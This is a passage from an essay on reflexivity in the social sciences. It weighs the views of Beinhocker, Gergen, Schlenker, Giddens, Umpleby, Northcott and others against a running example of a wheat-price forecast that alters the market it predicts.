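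Economists can also try to put Soros's kind of uncertainty into their models. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg, 2013) traces the difficulties of current theory to its neglect of Knightian uncertainty, and argues that mathematical models can allow for this uncertainty while economics remains an empirical science. A wheat model of this kind might assume only that growers plant less when they expect a lower price, without specifying how much less or how that will change over the years. The model would not give the economist a specific price to publish, but it would still predict that a lower forecast leads to a higher price, which data from enough harvests could refute.

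### Reflexive systems as complex systems

Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, accepts most of what Soros says about the economy but denies that it separates social science from natural science. He says a reflexive system needs agents with goals, ways to perceive and change their environment, and an internal model that links what they perceive to what they do. A thermostat has all this, so he adds two requirements. The agents must revise their models based on experience, and the system must be complex, with many different agents interacting and effects that are out of proportion to their causes.

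Complexity alone can make a system unpredictable. Beinhocker imagines a thermostat that sets the next temperature by the rule cT − cT², where T is the current temperature on a scale from 0 to 1 and c is a constant. If c is 2, the temperature settles at 0.5, and if c is 3.2, it ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. If c is 3.9, it keeps changing without ever repeating, and a tiny error in the first reading grows so quickly that even a forecaster who knows the rule exactly can't say what the temperature will be a hundred steps later.

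Beinhocker concludes that how hard a system is to study depends on its complexity, regardless of whether it is physical, biological, artificial or social. He places systems on a spectrum that runs from a ball rolling down a slope to the global economy. Two people playing a simple game with one equilibrium have more in common with the ball than with a banking crisis. A spreading banking crisis resembles an epidemic or the collapse of a food web.

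Beinhocker also answers Soros's complaint that reflexivity rules out definite predictions. He distinguishes a forecast, which is a statement about what will happen at a future time, from a prediction, which is anything that follows logically from a theory, including statements about the past. Biologists can't use evolutionary theory to forecast which species will exist in a million years. But Darwin wrote that his theory required fossils in rocks older than the Cambrian, and that their absence would be a strong objection to it. Researchers found such fossils about a century later. Similarly, economists can explain why financial bubbles go through certain phases but can't forecast when the next one will burst.

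One of Beinhocker's examples fails. He says that the efficient market hypothesis predicts a random walk, and that the facts refute it because large price movements follow a power law, which makes them far more common than under a bell curve. But a price can follow a random walk with occasional enormous steps. The power law refutes the assumption that the steps fit a bell curve, which is not part of the hypothesis.

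A larger problem is that Beinhocker's spectrum measures something other than reflexivity in the sense used here. The simplest wheat market contains one straight-line rule, and its growers believe whatever the economist tells them. It sits near the simple end of the spectrum and isn't reflexive by his definition, yet publishing a forecast of 6 still makes the forecast false. He does count a single bacterium swimming towards sugar as a reflexive system, although it has no beliefs about the theories applied to it. The same problem affects his argument that no science has timeless laws. He notes that atoms did not form until 379,000 years after the Big Bang, so chemistry had nothing to describe before then. Soros could reply that even if chemical laws are temporary, publishing them doesn't make them stop holding any sooner.

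The distinction between predictions and forecasts is still useful to the wheat economist, for a reason Beinhocker doesn't give. Darwin's theory could not affect fossils that were already in the rock. Likewise, the economist's formula could not have affected growers whose harvests were recorded before he was born, so he can test it on those records without worrying about reflexivity. If it fits a century of old records but fails in the first season after publication, he has good reason to suspect that growers responded to it. However, a good fit with the old records would be little evidence of how growers who have read his work will behave.

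Soros thinks that economists have copied natural science too closely. Beinhocker concludes nearly the opposite, that economics "has not been Popperian enough", because economists have kept theories that the evidence contradicts. He compares science to evolution, in which models compete, those that fit the data better survive for the time being, and nobody can claim to have reached the final truth. This account needs correcting for reflexive subjects, because a model that people believe may fit the data better than its rivals only by having altered the data. The comparison is fair only if researchers know what the data would have been without that model.

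### Social psychology as history

Gergen's conclusion in *Social Psychology as History* (1973) was more radical than Soros's. He held that social psychologists use scientific methods but that their theories are "primarily reflections of contemporary history". Physicists can accumulate laws because facts about falling bodies stay the same from one century to the next, whereas facts about how people treat one another change, partly because psychologists publish them.

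Gergen described three ways this happens. First, psychological terms carry praise or blame. Hardly anyone wants to be called authoritarian or conformist, so people who learn what the tests measure may hide the signs or overcompensate. Second, knowledge gives people new choices. Experiments in his day suggested that groups make riskier decisions after discussion. If everybody knew this, groups could correct for it, and the effect might vanish. Third, people in Western societies value freedom and individuality and dislike being predictable, so some will set out to prove a theory wrong. Gergen inferred that a strong theory may fail sooner than a weak one, because more people hear of it and have more reason to resist.

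The measured effects give Gergen some support. He suggested in 1973 that people who know about the bystander effect might become more willing to help. Students in Beaman's experiment did help more often after a lecture on it, though the difference could have been chance. McLean and Pontiff found that the stock characteristics with the highest returns in the original studies lost the most after publication, as one would expect if strong findings fail sooner. But the highest returns in any sample also owe the most to luck, so they would tend to fall furthest even if nobody read the studies.

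Gergen's second main argument is that culture changes for reasons unrelated to reflexivity, and theories that depend on people's learned habits can become inaccurate as it does. For example, the factors that predicted who would become a political activist early in the Vietnam War no longer did so later. Gergen also discussed the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and change some of them to feel better. The theory assumes that people can't stand inconsistency. Gergen saw no reason to think this was innate, and noted that some existentialist writers had celebrated irrational acts.

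He concluded from this that psychologists should spend more of their effort on current social problems, since "pure" research dates just as quickly. When asked for advice, they should describe the influences that may be at work, without apologising for being unable to predict the result. They should track how common and how strong particular dispositions are from decade to decade, as sociologists track voting. They should also compare cultures and search old records to learn which patterns last, and work with historians. He thought that patterns of behaviour change at different rates, and he expected some, such as avoiding physical pain, to survive both cultural change and any amount of psychological education.

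### Schlenker's reply

The psychologist Barry Schlenker argued in 1974 that ordinary science could handle these problems. *Crisis or Quandary in Social Psychology* (Berg, 1979) describes the debate that followed. Schlenker said that Gergen had looked for stability at the wrong level. In his view, the predictors of protest in a particular war are findings, which should be expected to vary, and a theory should explain why they vary. More general patterns, such as people's habit of judging themselves by comparison with others, seem to last. The psychologist Melvin Manis similarly suggested, in *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"*, that stable processes may operate on endlessly varied social contents. Gergen and another psychologist, Warren Thorngate, replied that such general patterns are too abstract to predict anything.

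Berg thought this part of the dispute had no solution. Any stable process psychologists find might break down in circumstances nobody has foreseen, and some undiscovered order might underlie whatever variation they find.

Schlenker's other answer was that a theory can take an "if/then" form, with historical circumstances, including people's knowledge of the theory, written into the "if". Berg objected that a psychologist could then explain away every failed replication as a change in history. Suppose that in 1965 more educated people are less authoritarian, and that by 1985 the relation has disappeared. The psychologist can say that it held under the conditions of 1965 but not those of 1985, and she would never learn whether the first result was real or an accident of 1965. Gergen (1976), in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, likewise concluded that continually qualifying theories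 makes them untestable.

The objection is right about conditions like "the circumstances of 1985", which stand for everything that happened to be true at the time. It doesn't apply to conditions that researchers can define and measure before they see the result, such as whether growers have read the forecast and believe it. An economist can ask growers whether they believe it, and can even choose at random who hears it, as in the experiments described earlier. If growers who believe the forecast plant as much as those who have never heard of it, the economist can't save the theory by appealing to what growers know. Schlenker's answer therefore works better for reflexivity, which sounds like the more threatening part of Gergen's case, than for slow changes in culture, which nobody can assign at random.

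Gergen considered a general theory of how people react to theories, but thought it would fail like the others because people could learn it and react to it too. Psychologists would then need a theory of those reactions. His example was a parent who stops offering rewards and pretends not to care what the child does, until the child says that the parent only claims not to care because they really want the child to do it.

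This regress can end, as it does in the wheat market, where it stops at the fixed point because growers who know why the economist chose 8 still have no reason to expect any other price. It continues in Gergen's family because the child wants to frustrate the parent, as in a game of matching pennies. The regress therefore shows that no theory can be safe from people determined to defeat it, but it doesn't establish how many such people there are.

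Gergen and Schlenker would treat the failed forecast differently. Gergen would take a price of 9 as a sign that the growers had changed and that the theory now belonged to the history of farming. He would still favour publishing, since growers who understand what drives the market can make better decisions, but he would prefer an account of the possibilities to a single figure. Schlenker would tell the economist to find the condition he had left out. That is better advice as long as the economist then states the condition and tests it on next year's harvest. If he needs a new condition every year, Gergen's description of his work would be more accurate.

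### Interpreting people who interpret you

Anthony Giddens's "double hermeneutic" gives another reason to treat the social sciences as different from the natural sciences. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation. In *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1976), Giddens argued that sociologists, unlike natural scientists, study subjects who already interpret their own lives. A sociologist has to learn the terms people use to understand their lives before she can describe what they are doing, and they can then adopt her terms. Giddens later gave the example of divorce statistics, which sociologists and officials compile and which people now consider when deciding whether to marry.

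An economist following this approach would do fieldwork before any mathematics. The economist may use "The price will be 6" to mean the average over the season, while a grower may take it to mean the price on market day. Some growers may hear it as a forecast and others as official advice to plant something else. Each reading would produce a different reaction function, and the economist could not tell from earlier years' price data which one to use.

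Giddens also noticed that when a new idea about society is good, people absorb it, and a generation later it looks like common sense. If wheat growers learn from the economist to expect 8, their children may think that was always obvious. Someone who judged the social sciences by how surprising their results seem now would therefore underrate them. The point is fair, but it can also be used to excuse trivial results, because some ideas seem obvious today because they always were.

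Giddens inferred that social life has no universal laws, since any generalisation about people depends on what they know. Nagel's answer applies here too, because a law can include what people know among its conditions. Giddens would have to reply that nobody can list in advance the concepts people will come to have. That is true of genuinely new concepts, but an interpretation must still be tested. If the economist thinks growers hear his forecast as advice, he can reword it and see whether they plant differently.

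Other writers apply the interpretation to the scholar. In *Outline for a Reflexive Epistemology*, Hamati-Ataya (2014) asks scholars to examine how their society shaped their own ideas, and presents epistemology as a sociological theory of knowledge that sets no standards of validity. This approach might help the economist see why he cares more about growers than about people who buy bread, but it includes no rule for judging his forecast.

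### Adding the observer

In 2014, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby proposed extending the philosophy of science. His "second-order science" grew out of the work of the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who wanted theories of systems to include the people observing those systems. According to Umpleby, the usual account of science leaves out how much attention a scientist pays to the observer and how much effect a theory has on the system it describes. He would add both as dimensions along which sciences can differ. Theories in astronomy have no effect on the systems they describe, so the usual account still applies there. Umpleby compared this to the way a new theory in physics should agree with the old one wherever the old one worked.

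A second-order report on the wheat market would include information that economists seldom publish: who made the forecast, what the forecaster stood to gain, and how much the forecaster expected it to move the price. The growers who suspected a forecaster of exaggerating because she traded in wheat herself could have judged her figure on better grounds if she had disclosed her planned purchases.

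But Popper's defenders also described reflexivity as an effect that a scientist can measure and include in a model. Perdomo and colleagues' theory of retraining already contains Umpleby's second dimension and stays within ordinary statistics. Umpleby proposes what scientists should describe, but he doesn't offer a new way to decide whether the description is correct. For the wheat forecast, his proposal leads to the same advice, to publish 8. It does add a duty to publish the expected effect along with the figure, which would make it harder for the economist to claim afterwards that he had foreseen the growers' response.

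### Fragile relations and local knowledge

In *Reflexivity and fragility* (2022), Northcott argued that these writers focused on the wrong property. He calls a relation fragile if it holds only now and then, or not for long, so that scientists can't rely on it from one case to the next. Some reflexive relations are robust. For example, a bank that everyone believes is failing will lose its deposits in almost any country and decade. Relations can also be fragile without being reflexive. A dry spring may ruin the wheat in one valley and do little harm in the next, even though wheat doesn't react to forecasts. Northcott concluded that fragility matters for method, and that reflexivity matters mainly when it causes fragility.

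Where relations are fragile, he thinks, researchers can use a general theory to decide what to look for but can't trust it to predict, so they have to gather detailed information about each case. Pollsters succeed this way. They have no accepted theory of how people choose a candidate. Instead, they ask a fresh sample of voters before every election and adjust the results for what they know about who answers and who turns out.

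The wheat economist could do the same. Each year the United States Department of Agriculture asks farmers what they intend to plant and publishes the totals in March, before much of the planting. An economist who publishes a forecast and surveys growers a few weeks later doesn't need to know their reaction function in advance, because he can observe the reaction as it happens. If his forecast fails, Northcott's approach would lead him to focus on whether he had gathered enough evidence about this season, more than on whether a general law had survived.

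This is probably the most useful advice in practice, but reflexivity still matters. The remedy for a fragile relation depends on the cause, since secrecy can protect a relation that breaks down when people hear of it but not one that breaks down because of the weather. Growers can also read about the survey. If the published totals show that everyone is planting less wheat, a grower may decide to plant more, and the economist again has to find a figure that will stay accurate once published. Local knowledge helps least with the first forecast of its kind, because there is not yet any reaction for a survey to record.

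### Judging a forecast by what it brings about

Each proposal so far concerns whether the forecast or theory was correct. Other philosophers think that when a model affects what it describes, scientists should also ask whether the effect was good.

*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (Philippe van Basshuysen, Lucie White, Donal Khosrowi and Mathias Frisch, 2021) argues that models can affect the epidemics they describe. Its example is the model that Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. It projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if the government took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. A week later, the government ordered a lockdown, and far fewer people died in that first wave. According to the paper, the model may have influenced the advice scientists gave, the policy the government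 chose and the precautions individuals took. Such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but a model can also succeed by changing the epidemic's course.

The projection was conditional, so the lower death toll doesn't show whether it was right or wrong. If 200,000 people would have died without any measures, the model exaggerated greatly but might still have saved lives. Whether it did depends partly on what the government would have done without it. Ministers could see hospitals filling up in Italy, and might have ordered the same lockdown a few days later.

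Lowe's account of self-fulfilling science raises the same issue. By his measure, a theory that has made people more selfish may describe them more accurately than it used to. That gain in accuracy is no reason to welcome the change, so a scientist who can foresee such an effect has to decide on other grounds whether she wants it.

In the wheat market, if the economist says nothing, growers plant for a price that is wrong by 6. A forecast of 6 is also wrong, but only by 3, and a forecast of 8 is exactly right. Growers who want to plant the right amount should therefore prefer a forecast of 8 to one of 6, and a forecast of 6 to silence. People who buy bread may prefer silence to either forecast, because it gives them the cheapest wheat. A forecast of 14 would be better still for them, because growers who believed it would plant so much that the price fell to 5.

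A standard based only on effects could permit that lie. Performative optimality, which ranks models by the results each would produce, would also permit it if the loss measured the price of bread instead of the prediction error. In practice, growers would stop believing the economist after a season or two, and he would lose the power to help anyone. But his lie would be wrong even before they found him out, for moral reasons that these epistemologies barely address.

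It makes sense to judge the equation, the forecast and the decision to publish separately. A price of 9 after a forecast of 6 supports 12 − 0.5P as a description of the market, but it also means the economist's forecast was wrong. Whether he should have published it depends on who gained and lost as a result, including people who never read it. Van Basshuysen and his colleagues need not disagree, since they offer a model's effect as an additional kind of success, not a replacement for accuracy.

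Governments have sometimes judged forecasts almost entirely by their effects. In September 1927, the United States Department of Agriculture announced that cotton prices were likely to fall, and they fell sharply. A forecast of low prices can lower the price at once, because merchants who believe it hurry to sell the cotton they hold, but it can also raise the price after the next harvest, because growers who believe it plant less. The forecast may have contributed to the fall in 1927, or the department may simply have been right about the market. In 1929, without establishing which, Congress prohibited government publications from predicting cotton prices. The ban covered accurate predictions as well as inaccurate ones, and it lasted until 2008.
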